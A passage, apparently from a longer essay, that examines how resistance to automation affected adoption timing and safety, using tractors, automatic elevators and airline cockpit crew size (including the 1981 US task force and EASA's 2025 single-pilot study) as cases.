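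The model's predictions closely matched the actual number of tractors. Tractor quality more than doubled over the period, while farm wages halved in the early 1930s and then doubled between 1940 and 1950. Horses needed more labour than tractors, so they became expensive to keep only when wages rose. If wages are held at their 1910 level, the model gives about 30 percent too few tractors in the late 1950s, and if quality is held at its 1910 level, the shortfall is severe. Farmers therefore seem slow to adopt tractors only if a 1910 tractor is assumed to be as good as a 1960 one.

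The match is less impressive than it looks because Manuelli and Seshadri chose some of the model's numbers to fit the data for 1910 and 1960. The real test is how well it fits the years in between. The model also takes prices and quality as given, so it would not capture any resistance that made tractors more expensive or held back their design. Even so, it shows that an S-shaped adoption curve lasting half a century can come from ordinary profit-seeking.

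How long a wait is normal? Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated the time between a technology's invention and its adoption for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. Records of first use are often missing, so they inferred the date from the shape of later use. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, give a simplified form of the curve:

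$$y_t = a + bt + c\,\ln(t - \tau - D)$$

Here $y_t$ is the logarithm of the amount of the technology in use in year $t$, $\tau$ is the year of invention, and $D$ is the adoption lag. The last term climbs steeply just after the technology arrives and then flattens, with a slope of $c/10$ after ten years and $c/50$ after fifty. The bend in the curve therefore gives the arrival date even if the early records are lost. How heavily a country uses the technology affects the height of the curve, $a$, so the method can distinguish a country with few telephones from one that got them late.

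The average adoption lag was 45 years. In the 2008 version of the study, Comin and Hobijn attributed 54 percent of the variation in lags to differences between technologies and only 18 percent to differences between countries. Their model has a single term for all barriers to adoption, so it cannot distinguish a strike from a shortage of capital. The estimates are good for judging whether a wait was unusually long, but not for explaining why.

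The normal wait has also become shorter. Across 31 technologies and 139 countries, Fink and colleagues found an average wait of 41 years. The average fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 for those invented since 2000. Some of that fall is inevitable, since a technology invented in 2005 cannot yet have a wait of 50 years.

### When a late date is evidence

To tell from an adoption date whether resistance caused a delay, researchers need a comparable place, firm or period without that resistance. The comparison has to account for market size, wages, the quality of the early machines and the other equipment they needed, all of which slowed the adoption of dial telephones and tractors. Comparisons across eras also have to account for adoption lags generally becoming shorter over time.

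Comparing two places is seldom enough to show whether resistance delayed automation. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial telephones in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, waited until March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute gaps like this to the separate decisions of local managers. If Lowell's operators had gone on strike in 1925, the strike would seem to have delayed dial telephones there by fourteen years.

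The same caution applies to the threshing machine, because English farm labour was cheap in the 1830s and Manuelli and Seshadri's result suggests that low wages alone can keep a labour-saving machine off farms. The better evidence that the riots mattered is that farmers in the same districts had been using the machines before 1830 and stopped afterwards. Automatic elevators took about half a century to replace their attendants, and the dial telephone, which met no revolt, took at least as long.

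## Elevators without operators

Removing elevator operators raised a safety question because their mistakes could kill people, whereas a telephone operator's mistake usually meant a wrong number. Some passengers refused to ride without an operator. Push-button elevators appeared in the 1890s, yet New York still had 35,000 elevator operators in 1950. In a popular account, a strike and a few devices that reassured passengers then brought about the switch to automatic elevators, but the evidence for this is weak.

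### What the operator did

The operator moved a lever to start the car, judged when to slow it so that it stopped level with the floor, and worked the doors. Large buildings also needed someone to coordinate the cars. Li's *Woolworth Building Elevators* describes the system in the New York skyscraper, which opened in 1913. A dispatcher watched a board of lamps showing where each car was. If a car could not stop for a waiting passenger, the dispatcher passed the signal to the next car. A telephone in each car connected the operator to the dispatcher.

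When a car stopped a few inches too high or low, passengers tripped but were seldom seriously hurt. Most deaths happened at the doors to the shaft, where operators sometimes left a door unlocked or started the car while people were still getting on or off. *Results of a Survey of Elevator Interlocks* (Oakes and Dickinson, 1921), written for the US Bureau of Standards, reported coroners' records of 721 elevator deaths in Manhattan between 1907 and 1918. Of those killed, 292 fell down the shaft and 335 were crushed by a moving car against the landing or the door frame. The other 13 percent died from all other causes, including broken cables and falling cars.

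The Bureau also found that about 30 percent of the door latches it checked were out of order. *Elevator Accidents 1870-1920* (2019), an article in the trade magazine Elevator World, describes a death in the Reliance Building in 1906. Frank Parkhurst saw the shaft doors half open on the seventh floor and stepped forward, but the car was at the sixth. He fell onto its roof, and it crushed him against the wall.

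The remedy was the *interlock*, a device that stops the car from leaving until the shaft door is shut and locked, and keeps the door locked when the car is elsewhere. Philadelphia required interlocks on passenger elevators, where four people died in 1918, three of them operators or mechanics. Freight elevators, which were not required to have them, killed 19 that year. Oakes and Dickinson also collected newspaper reports from across the country and estimated that interlocks could have prevented 73.8 percent of deaths among the public.

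An interlock is a small piece of automation because it takes a decision away from the operator. People sometimes overrode it. In one check of 504 landings in uptown Manhattan, 148 were unprotected because someone had left the emergency override on, although nothing was wrong with the elevator.

### From private houses to office towers

Inventors designed the first push-button elevators for people with no training. Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, a series by the historian Lee Gray, traces them through their patents. Andrew Coyle's 1891 design had a button in the car for each floor and a call button at each landing. Cyprien Mailloux, an electrical engineer, had private houses in mind in the 1890s and wanted a notice at every landing warning that the elevator would not work unless all the landing doors were closed.

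These elevators answered one call at a time and stopped accurately only at low speed. Passengers had to open and close both the car door and the shaft door. This was tolerable in a house or a small apartment block but unworkable in an office tower during the morning rush.

In the 1920s engineers solved part of the problem with automatic levelling, which allowed a fast car to stop flush with the floor, and *collective control*, which registered everyone's calls and answered those in the car's direction of travel one after another. David Lindquist, Edward Dunn and David Larson of Otis filed patent applications for several versions of collective control in 1925. In one, an operator still pressed the buttons, worked the doors and started the car. Another, filed in May, needed no operator and brought more cars into service as demand rose, according to Elevator World.

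Otis advertised its push-button control as "safer and surer than human hands and heads". In 1927 an Otis representative also promoted the savings, telling building owners that two elevators running day and night needed four operators, at about $4,000 a year. But passengers still had to open and close the doors by hand in the version without an operator. Gray suggests that the powered doors of the time may have been too crude to use safely without an operator, and busy buildings typically did not use this version.

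In 1950 Otis announced a door that detected a person in its path and reversed before touching them. An advertisement by Otis (1960) in Hong Kong recommended it for fast elevators without operators. Engineers still disagreed about whether such elevators could handle office crowds, according to Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design*. Joshua Shirley, a construction supervisor at Otis, thought they were impractical in busy office buildings, and in 1950 he applied to patent a system for controlling the cars from the ground floor using closed-circuit television. Charles Lerch, an engineer in Chicago, wrote in a 1953 patent application that automatic elevators were "substantially safer" than manual ones because they did not depend on human judgement. He was trying to patent an accessory for them and gave no accident figures in the passage.

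Much of the half-century delay, then, came from the lack of a machine that could do the operator's job in a large building. The dial telephone was similarly delayed until the equipment around it was ready.

### Nervous passengers and talking cars

Gray told the radio reporter Steve Henn that people walked into the early automatic elevators, looked around and walked straight out to find the operator. Henn, in *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, concluded that the public took more than 50 years to become comfortable with them.

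The best evidence from the time is a 1954 New Yorker article, which Gray quotes at length in Elevator World's *Talking Elevators*. It reported that manufacturers had made self-service elevators extremely capable, but that the public "remains leery of" them. Most elevators going into big new buildings were automatic, yet owners kept operators in them until convinced that tenants were brave enough to press the buttons themselves.

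The New Yorker was writing about Westinghouse's "Phantom Voice", a set of tape recordings introduced that summer in one of the ten automatic cars in New York's National Distillers Building. The voice asked passengers to press a button, told them to let go of the door and explained how to restart the car if someone had pressed the red emergency button. Another message began "Be calm". Otis showed its own version, Elevoice, in June 1955. The New Yorker expected owners to silence the cars once tenants got used to them.

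This is good evidence that the unease existed, but not of how common it was. The New Yorker's article was partly a joke, and an engineering magazine said Elevoice was meant to prevent confusion, which is different from fear. Keeping operators in automatic cars did little harm to safety, because passengers already had the machine's levelling and controls. The cost fell mainly on the owners, who went on paying wages.

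### The strike of 1945

In Henn's account, the turning point was a September 1945 strike by New York's elevator operators that brought the city to a standstill. Building owners demanded a change, and the industry set out to persuade people to ride alone. Gizmodo and other popular outlets have repeated the story.

The Timaru Herald's *Liftmen Strike* (1945) reported that 11,000 elevator operators and maintenance workers walked out of 975 Manhattan office buildings on 24 September. Office workers climbed the stairs of the Empire State Building. The union's own account, SEIU 32BJ's *Our History*, says that about 1.5 million New Yorkers would not cross the picket lines or climb the stairs. After five days both sides accepted Governor Dewey's call for an arbitrator, as the Evening Post's *Lift Strike Ends* (1945) reported.

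But the strikers were not resisting automation. Keller (1945), in *Trade Union Notes*, a column in a socialist newspaper, reported in June that members had voted 6,780 to 199 to strike for shorter hours and higher wages. Parziale (2021), in a thesis on the strike, treats it as part of the national wave of strikes that followed the war and stresses the support other workers gave.

It is also doubtful that the strike caused the later automation. New York City already had rules for the technology, and its *Article 14. Elevators* (1938) defined self-service elevators, collective control and cars that could switch between manual and automatic operation. The strike ended with a ten-year peace agreement, which should have made owners less worried about another strike. The Empire State Building kept its operators for 18 more years.

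A newspaper report, *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963), describes the building's plan to install 58 automatic elevators for $2 million and dismiss 65 operators. Management expected to recover the cost within five years, which implies a saving of about $6,000 a year for each operator dismissed, so wages alone could justify the change. According to the union's president, New York had 10,000 operators by then, down from 35,000 in 1950.

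The strike may still have persuaded some owners to convert earlier. Testing this would require comparing New York with a city that had similar buildings and no strike, which nobody seems to have done. If the strike had any effect, it sped up automation, which would fit Feigenbaum and Gross's finding that cities with unionised telephone operators got dial service slightly sooner.

There is also little sign that the operators' union argued for laws requiring an operator on safety grounds. Some cities made operators pass an examination, and a California court upheld one such licensing ordinance in *In Re Stone*, but licensing was a way of making manual elevators safer. One municipal code on eCode360, a website of local laws, requires a competent operator in passenger elevators but exempts fully automatic ones.

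### Tenants in court

The most determined opponents were tenants in Manhattan apartment houses. In 1949 a tenant on West 75th Street sued on behalf of his neighbours to stop the owner from converting the elevators. Brisach (1949), in *Richman v. Fleisher*, granted a permanent injunction for reasons unrelated to safety: the leases promised manual elevators, and the building had provided them on 1 March 1943, when rent control froze rents and services.

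Two similar suits, *Popper v. Emaneu Realty Corp* (1951) and *Fireman v. Newcraft Assocs* (1951), reached judges early in 1951. That March the New York Appellate Division, in *Michaels v. Macan Estates, Inc* (1951), ruled against the tenants of a 17-storey building on Broadway, most of whom had signed leases that allowed the change. The owner had offered evidence on the relative safety of automatic elevators, and it might have been informative, but the trial court refused to hear it. The appellate decision came about eighteen months after the owner signed the contract for the conversion.

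Rent control gave tenants another way to resist, because owners needed the state rent administrator's permission to convert without lowering the rent. The administrator sometimes required a doorman or lobby attendant around the clock. In one building, an attendant would have cost as much as running the elevator by hand, according to the New York Appellate Division's decision in *R. E. Associates, Inc. v. McGoldrick* (1952). The court sided with that owner because the building had no doorman when the tenants signed their leases.

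A year later the court decided differently. Breitel (1953), in *Jerlan Holding Corp. v. McGoldrick*, reasoned that elevator men had also guarded the lobby, discouraging intruders and helping tenants who were very old, very young or ill. The owner of the 15-storey building therefore had to either employ a lobby attendant day and night or accept lower rents. Aurelio (1957), in *Katz 737 Corp. v. Weaver*, upheld a similar condition for a building on Park Avenue but struck out a requirement for floor indicators costing almost $4,000, because he saw no rational connection between the indicators and the conversion.

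These tenants changed the conditions under which owners could introduce automatic elevators. If they reduced any danger, it was the danger from strangers in the building. The 1963 newspaper report mentions young women who would not board an empty car and doormen who watched passengers on television screens. It adds that no police figures showed a rise in crime since automatic elevators had become popular.

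### Reassurance features and safety features

A feature can make passengers calmer, safer, or both. *The Evolution of Elevators*, an article by the Otis engineer Nichols, lists reducing passengers' anxiety separately from improving safety. The features that popular accounts credit with winning over the public had quite different origins.

Manufacturers introduced the recorded voice to reassure passengers during the change to elevators without operators, and the New Yorker treated the voice as temporary. It may have kept a few people from blocking the doors, but there are no figures on this.

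The stop button, which Henn called the biggest calming device ever invented, was older than the fear it supposedly calmed. Otis's 1925 designs had a safety switch in cars both with and without an operator, and New York's 1938 code defined an emergency stop switch that cut the power. Later rules restricted the switch. Florida Administrative Code's *Emergency Stop Switches and In-Car Stop Switches* permits it in a passenger car with solid walls only if the elevator dates from before 14 May 1979, and owners may remove it with written approval. Cars with openings in the walls must have one, probably because stopping helps a person whose hand or clothing has caught in the shaft, while in a closed car it mostly strands people between floors.

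Operators and dispatchers were the first to use elevator telephones, as in the Woolworth Building. Later, the telephone let trapped passengers call for help. A recent revision of the American elevator code changed the rules on emergency communication so that passengers with impaired hearing could also use it, according to ANSI's *ASME A17.1-2025*. A telephone shortens the time passengers are trapped and may save someone who is ill, but it does not prevent crushing accidents.

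Automation made door sensors necessary because there was no longer an operator to notice a passenger in the doorway. Otis developed its sensor to sell elevators. No one seems to have measured how many injuries it prevented.

Interlocks did the most for safety, and engineers, insurers and public inspectors pressed for them while operators were still running the cars. In some places owners fitted them only after an insurance inspector's notice. Elevator World's *California's Elevator Safety Orders, 1915-1918* records that the state's committees on elevator safety included building owners, insurers, Otis, the state accident commission and the union of the workers who built elevators. The first national code followed in 1921, and Elevator World's *The First Elevator Inspectors' Manual* lists three more editions by 1937. Owners sometimes fought such rules. Some in Chicago persuaded a trial judge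 to void the city's requirement for certain safety devices, but a higher Illinois court reversed the judgment. Interlocks still matter, as a fatal accident described by OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, shows. Incorrect wiring had bypassed them, and a car moved off with its doors open and crushed a man.

Robotaxi companies now retell this history to their advantage. Waymo's *Examples of Automation That Raised Eyebrows Before Becoming Mainstream* says that features such as a telephone helped people become comfortable with driverless elevators, and suggests that self-driving cars may follow the same path. Its account leaves out interlocks and the decades of deaths at shaft doors that led cities to require them. The public came to accept a machine that engineers and regulators had already made much safer, which reassuring features alone would not have done.

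### Did the objections make elevators safer?

Resistance delayed the switch to elevators without operators, but probably not by much. Nervous tenants kept operators in some automatic cars for a time, and lawsuits and rent rules held up conversions in individual buildings. Before about 1950, the limits of the machines explain the delay better than resistance does, at least in busy buildings.

Objections changed some designs and rules. Manufacturers added voices because passengers were uneasy, and the rent administrator required lobby attendants because tenants would lose the protection of the elevator men. Neither change made the elevator itself safer, except for any small effect the voices had at the doors.

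It is unknown whether the accident rate fell when the operators left. No national agency collected accident statistics before 1920, according to Elevator World's *Elevator Accidents 1870-1920 Statistics*, and there appear to be no published rates that compare elevators with and without operators. A radio commentary, *Elevators* (2000), put American deaths at about 15 a year among 45 billion passengers. The newspaper reports that Oakes and Dickinson collected include 407 deaths of members of the public in five and a half years, or more than 70 a year, when there were far fewer elevators. Elevators clearly became much safer, but between the two counts they gained interlocks, levelling, better doors and national codes as well as losing their operators. Automation also ended operator deaths by removing operators from the cars.

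## Airline pilots and the size of the cockpit crew

The Manhattan tenants who wanted to keep their elevator operators had almost no accident figures to argue with, but airline pilots had plenty. Pilots' unions have twice fought plans to take a person out of the cockpit. The first plan removed the flight engineer, and the current one would remove the second pilot for part of the flight. Jobs were at stake both times, but the unions also argued that a smaller crew would be more dangerous, which outsiders could test. The claim about flight engineers largely failed when an American task force tested it in 1981. The claim about second pilots has held up so far, after researchers working for the European regulator tested it in a study published in 2025.

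### What the flight engineer did

McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981), in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, trace the flight engineer's job to 1933, when Pan American began carrying a mechanic on some aircraft to make repairs in flight or at remote airfields. By the 1940s the flight engineer on a large propeller airliner also controlled engine power and kept track of fuel. After a series of accidents to four-engined airliners, American regulators ruled in 1948 that every transport aircraft with a takeoff weight above 80,000 pounds must carry a flight engineer. The airlines had objected that domestic flights no longer needed any of the engineer's traditional duties.

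The rule guaranteed a third seat, and two unions fought over who should fill it. The Flight Engineers' International Association wanted a highly qualified mechanic, and the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) wanted a qualified pilot. Each union warned Eastern Air Lines that its members would not fly the airline's new jets unless the third crew member met its requirement. Cole, Wallen and Whiting (1958) investigated the strike threat at Eastern and concluded in *Report to the President by the Emergency Board* that the dispute was mainly between the two groups of employees. In 1961 a federal mediation board sided with the pilots at one airline, and labour disputes at other airlines followed. ALPA had a direct interest in keeping the third seat if pilots were to fill it.

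Engineers made the third seat unnecessary largely by rearranging the cockpit. In the DC-9, a short-haul jet, Douglas placed all the flight controls within reach of either pilot, put the instruments and warning lights where both could see them, and simplified the other systems. In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the weight rule with a requirement that manufacturers of new aircraft show that the proposed crew could handle the workload. It approved the DC-9 for two pilots that year and the Boeing 737 in 1967.

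### Three people in a two-person jet

The FAA set only a minimum crew size, and the pilots' union, ALPA, could still bargain for a larger one. United Air Lines and its pilots disagreed about how many people the 737 needed, and federal arbitrators found that two should eventually be enough but that a third would add to safety while the aircraft was new. In 1970 an arbitration panel ordered three-person crews on United's 737s for the length of the next contract, and the decision influenced Western, Wien and Frontier. In 1971 an arbitrator allowed Aloha Airlines to use two-person crews because it flew in fair weather and light traffic.

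One by one, airlines then dropped the third pilot. Frontier's pilots accepted a contract for two-pilot crews in 1976. Wien's went on strike over the change in 1977, and a presidential board settled the dispute in 1979 by persuading them to accept two. By 1981 only United and Western still flew the 737 with three.

According to the chronology that McLucas and his colleagues compiled, the FAA certified the 737 for a crew of two from the start, and arbitration and contracts put the third person in the cockpit. ALPA's own account is simpler. In *Aviation's Safeguard*, an article for the union's magazine, Freeze writes that Boeing required three people at first, partly because of ALPA's policy, and that the union agreed to two only after rigorous testing.

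The argument peaked over the DC-9-80, a new version of the DC-9 that the FAA approved for two pilots in August 1980. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reported that the government set up a task force after an agreement with ALPA averted a walkout on 2 March 1981. On 5 March, President Reagan appointed John McLucas, a former head of the FAA; Fred Drinkwater, who ran aircraft operations at a NASA research centre; and Howard Leaf, an Air Force general and former test pilot. He gave them 120 days. They held ten days of hearings and sat in the cockpit on dozens of flights.

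The task force of McLucas and colleagues examined the pilots' safety claim instead of dismissing them as self-interested. It reasoned that a union that forced needless costs on airlines could put its own members out of work, just as a manufacturer that caused crashes would lose customers. This was generous to the union, because the whole airline bears the cost of a third pilot, whereas the third pilot loses a job if the position is cut.

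### The rival accident studies

Each side had brought studies, and the task force found faults in all the main ones.

The FAA's study found a significantly lower accident rate for jets with two-person crews. It left out accidents that the cockpit crew could not have influenced, but applied its exclusion rules inconsistently. When McLucas and his colleagues reapplied the rules, they excluded another 50 accidents, and the two-person rate became slightly, but not significantly, higher than the three-person rate.

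Boeing had also found from worldwide records that jets with two-person crews were safer. The task force accepted the data but rejected the conclusion. Few accidents showed any sign that crew size had mattered, even among those where the crew had made a mistake. Often only the pilot at the controls had time to act.

ALPA objected that Boeing's group of aircraft with three-person crews included wide-body jets, which had higher accident rates. The objection was fair, but ALPA then added propeller-driven airliners to the two-person group, and these had significantly more crew-related accidents than jets with two-person crews. ALPA also relied on a 1969 study of United's 737s, in which the third crew member spotted more traffic and more missed procedures than either pilot, but everyone on those flights knew the study's purpose and had a stake in the result.

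### The task force's own comparison

McLucas and his colleagues then started again from the raw records of scheduled American passenger jets from 1971 to 1980. They counted 230 accidents, meaning events that caused a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. Investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor in 74 of them.

| Accidents, 1971–1980 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
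|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the gap in the first row was statistically significant, and turbulence injuries on the Boeing 747 accounted for most of it. The rates also imply that three-person jets flew for about 1.8 hours per departure and two-person jets for about 0.9. Most accidents happen near airports, so an aircraft that spends longer in cruise looks safer per hour even if its crew is no better. The last row seems to favour the unions, but this could reflect longer flights rather than safer crews. The task force therefore gave more weight to the rates per departure.

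Airlines flew the 737 with both sizes of crew, which allowed something close to a controlled trial. There was no significant difference there either. The comparison was not quite fair, because Aloha had won the right to a smaller crew on the grounds that its routes were easy.

The accident records rule out a large benefit from a third crew member, but not a small one. Two-person jets made about 19 million departures in more than 14 years, so at 1.46 crew-related accidents per million, they would have had only about 28 of the 74 such accidents. With so few cases, even if a third person had prevented a quarter of them, the difference would probably not have been statistically significant.

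ALPA's best evidence came from incidents that did not end in accidents. NASA ran a voluntary system for pilots and controllers to report their own mistakes, and ALPA found that two-person crews reported straying from their assigned altitude more often. The task force checked and got a similar result, and it agreed that two-person crews reported more problems with distractions. But nobody verified the reports, and the forms did not record crew size, which the staff could work out for only 86 of 149 reports from two-engined aircraft. The difference did not show up in accidents or rule violations.

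The case for a "third pair of eyes" was weaker. The third crew member saw the other aircraft first in 37 percent of the near-collisions that three-person crews reported and saw in time to avoid, when chance alone would give about a third. The worst recent collision, over San Diego in 1978, involved a Boeing 727, a type flown by three-person crews.

The task force reported on 2 July 1981. Its members unanimously concluded that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that a third crew member "would not be justified in the interest of safety". They concluded the same about the designs for the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310, subject to certification tests.

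### What the pilots got instead

McLucas and his colleagues thought that the size of the crew had become a rallying point for other worries, some of them more important. They answered many of these worries with recommendations that applied to crews of any size.

| The pilots' complaint | The recommendation |
|---|---|
| Test pilots, who do not fly airline schedules, judge the workload | Add experienced airline pilots to the FAA's certification teams |
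| Complex new systems change the pilot's work and may fail | Hire software experts at the FAA and set procedures for certifying software and tracking changes to it |
| Airlines may send out aircraft with some equipment not working | Test combinations of failures when deciding the size of the crew |
| Crowded skies call for another lookout | Give electronic collision avoidance the highest priority, and require altitude-reporting transponders in busy airspace |
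| Company calls and cabin problems distract the pilots | Keep such demands out of the cockpit and train cabin crew to manage without the pilots |
| A pilot may collapse at the controls | Train all crews to recognise even subtle signs and take over |

Two of the most important changes were already under way. The FAA chose its collision avoidance system, TCAS, on 23 June 1981, nine days before the report. TCAS warns pilots of nearby aircraft and, in its advanced version, tells them to climb or descend. ALPA had urged the FAA to use the radar beacons that many aircraft already carried, and TCAS could work with them, so the union may have influenced the design. But collisions did more than the crew dispute to bring in TCAS. Congress made it compulsory for airliners only in 1987, after a 1986 collision between a jet and a small plane over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people.

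The FAA had also already proposed to ban unnecessary talk and tasks during critical phases of flight. This "sterile cockpit" rule dates from 1981, and accounts of its origin usually cite crashes in which the crew had been chatting, such as one at Charlotte, North Carolina, in 1974.

ALPA's clearest influence was on the tests for the DC-9-80. The union wanted full simulations of difficult flights, with crews of two and three. The FAA refused, saying suitable simulators did not exist, but it and Douglas included many of ALPA's suggested conditions in a trial that imitated airline schedules. For the 757 and 767, the FAA also planned to publish the basis for certification so that outsiders could comment. It is uncertain whether the task force was the reason the FAA hired software experts or put airline pilots on its teams.

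Resistance delayed the 737 with a two-person crew by about nine years at Frontier and more than thirteen at United, counting from 1967. The aircraft itself still flew, and airlines flew DC-9s with two pilots throughout. Resistance also made one certification trial more realistic and prompted sensible advice, some of which the FAA was already following. There is no good evidence that any of this lowered the hazard rate. Crew-related accidents became much rarer during the 1970s, but smaller crews did at least as well per departure as larger ones. The third crew member made little measurable difference to deaths and mainly affected the airlines' costs.

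### One pilot awake

Two pilots became the norm, and EU rules now require two at the controls of any turbojet airliner. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began work on an exception after manufacturers approached it. Under *extended minimum-crew operations*, one pilot would fly alone during part of the cruise while the other slept. Both would be at the controls for takeoff and landing. A second concept, *single-pilot operations*, would have one pilot fly the entire flight alone.

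Long flights now carry extra pilots so that crew members can take turns to rest. According to the news site Travel Tomorrow, Airbus and Dassault applied to EASA between 2019 and 2022 with a concept meant to reduce how many are needed. Airbus argued that new technology would let pilots organise their time in the cockpit better.

Pilots may already nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, a practice known as controlled rest. European guidance then gives them 20 minutes to wake up fully. The new arrangement would leave one pilot alone for two hours or more at a time.

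Unions objected as early as the research stage. In 2018 the US House of Representatives passed a provision to fund research into cargo flights with one pilot, or with a pilot on the ground. ALPA's supporters sent Congress more than 5,000 messages in 48 hours, and Congress dropped the provision, as Freeze recounts with approval. This may have prevented a bad idea from gaining momentum, but it also removed one source of evidence on whether the idea was bad.

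In 2022 the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) told ICAO, the UN aviation agency, that nothing had proved safer than having a second rested and qualified pilot on the flight deck, according to Fortune's *Airlines pushing one pilot in cockpit passenger jets instead of two* (2022). Governments were divided, and more than 40 countries had asked ICAO to help make single-pilot flying possible, FLYING's *Single Pilot Ops ‘A Profit-Driven Scheme,’ Pilot Unions Say* reported.

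### The European study

EASA commissioned a study from a group led by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, with the German centre DLR among its partners. Its main question was whether one pilot in cruise could be as safe as two. The researchers listed what can happen in a flight, from routine radio calls to an engine failure, and compared how one pilot and two would deal with each event (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025, *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*). They drew on earlier research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. One experiment, in an Airbus A320 simulator, covered tiredness, boredom and *sleep inertia*, the grogginess that follows sleep. The other, in an A350 simulator, covered normal flight and equipment failures. The simulated solo period lasted 150 minutes, including the time the sleeping pilot needed to wake up and take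 a briefing.

The hardest problem was a pilot falling ill or asleep. In an older simulator study, a colleague took an average of 90 seconds to notice a subtle incapacitation. The researchers found no single instrument that could detect every form of it. Body sensors might do better, but pilots would probably not accept them. A flight attendant could look in every 15 minutes, but that may be too late, and cargo flights have no cabin crew.

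In 80 percent of the crews in the A320 experiment, pilots reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Many pilots in the survey also described dozing off, or seeing a colleague do so, on ordinary flights. Fatigue is therefore a problem with two pilots as well, but the second pilot can notice it.

A pilot who has just woken is a poor backup at first, as earlier research suggests that sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes. The simulator experiment found no effect on crew performance, but it had few participants, and in its engine-fire scenario the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit. Most participants in the A350 experiment found it hard to follow the rule that a woken pilot must wait before helping, especially when that pilot was the captain.

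Some emergencies require a response within seconds. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people typically remain able to act for only 15 to 30 seconds. A sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask within that time.

A lone pilot also has nobody to catch a mistake. In one simulated medical emergency, the pilot chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew corrected the error only after the second pilot came back. A lone pilot would also have to stay strapped in, but healthy people go on average only a little more than two hours between trips to the toilet.

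Some results were more favourable. Pilots in the A320 experiment rated their workload as at worst busy but comfortable, and crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted solo period as they did otherwise. Pilots who woke their colleague early in a medical emergency had less work than those who waited.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate that solo cruising is as safe as the existing method. EASA's summary said that equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with the current cockpit design. This does not show that solo cruising is dangerous. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of several of the systems meant to make up for the missing pilot, so the study could not judge how well they worked. The study put the burden of proof on the side that wanted the change, which is reasonable when the existing method is as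 safe as airline flying.

The study also cast doubt on the business case. Assuming that the legal limits on pilots' working hours would stay the same, the researchers found few savings and some new costs for equipment, procedures and training. The savings depend on using fewer pilots on long flights, which would probably require regulators to relax the limits.

### Unions or evidence?

EASA responded by turning its rulemaking towards a "smart cockpit" for two-pilot crews, which would ease the pilots' workload and monitor their alertness. It will consider solo cruising only if the technology is first shown to work well on ordinary flights with both pilots present. This is a clever way to learn from use, because the second pilot is still there when the technology makes a mistake.

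Unions claimed some of the credit for the pause. In *RCO Update*, published in ALPA's magazine, Francis (2025) wrote that the partnership between ALPA, IFALPA and the European Cockpit Association had proved effective. AFM's *European Regulator Halts Single-Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025) reported that the pause followed strong union opposition, but this does not show that the opposition caused it.

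The dates suggest that technical doubts mattered more. In February 2023 an EASA official called full single-pilot flying by 2030 "absolutely not realistic" because automation had not advanced far enough, according to Aviacionaldia's *European regulator rules out single pilot flying by 2030* (2023). EASA was still considering solo cruising then, with 2027 as a possible date. *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reported that EASA postponed its decision to 2030 in January 2025, five months before the study came out. Gilbert's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* noted that EASA's plan that month already called for changes to the cockpit, so the study's result surprised few people.

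EASA was managing the study and may have known its early results by January. Union pressure may also have made officials more cautious, though the published findings don't depend on it. Sleep inertia and the lack of a reliable incapacitation detector would have been obstacles even if no pilot had complained. EASA itself set the requirement to match the safety of two pilots, and manufacturers had to meet it with or without union pressure.

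The unions have become more absolute since the first dispute. In 1981 ALPA conceded that a third crew member might one day be unnecessary if conditions improved, so evidence could settle the matter. The current campaign, Safety Starts with 2, unconditionally demands at least two pilots on every flight. ALPA still makes claims that researchers can test, though no result would meet a demand for two pilots in all circumstances. In a 2025 press release, for example, it argued that no data exist to predict how solo cruising would affect fatigue, particularly between 2 and 6 in the morning.

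The safety claim and the jobs claim have also moved closer together. In May 2026 ALPA's *Multiplying Engagement* described the proposal as a business decision disguised as innovation. In December the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), whose member unions represent about 16.5 million workers, joined the campaign. Its *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* warns about a pilot without backup and also complains that flight attendants and ground crews are overstretched. The ITF's campaign page, *Safety Starts With 2*, calls smaller cockpit crews the leading edge of "automation-driven de-staffing".

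The federation has also cited its own survey, in which 76 percent of people were uncomfortable about flying with no pilot on board, according to FLYING's *Global Transport Workers Push Back Against Single-Pilot Operations*. That result is weak evidence of how people feel about flying while one of two pilots is asleep.

The decision on solo cruising has slipped by three years, mostly because of the state of the technology, and it is unclear how much the unions contributed to the delay. In the United States, ALPA did stop a federal research programme. EASA has changed the direction of its rules, mainly because of the study. If manufacturers build the alertness monitors EASA wants, two-pilot flights could become safer, and the unions say they support automation that helps a crew of two. But manufacturers may lose interest once the technology no longer offers a way to cut a pilot from the crew.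 Dubois suggested in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe* that Airbus's advanced automation projects may stay at the research stage for some years.

No airline uses solo cruising yet, so no hazard rate has changed. Waiting probably causes few extra deaths, because the current method was already very safe in 1980, when scheduled American airlines made more than four million passenger flights without a fatal accident. Solo cruising might save lives only by leaving both pilots better rested for the landing, and Rutten and her colleagues could not tell whether it would.

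## Nuclear power: stricter standards, higher costs and fewer plants

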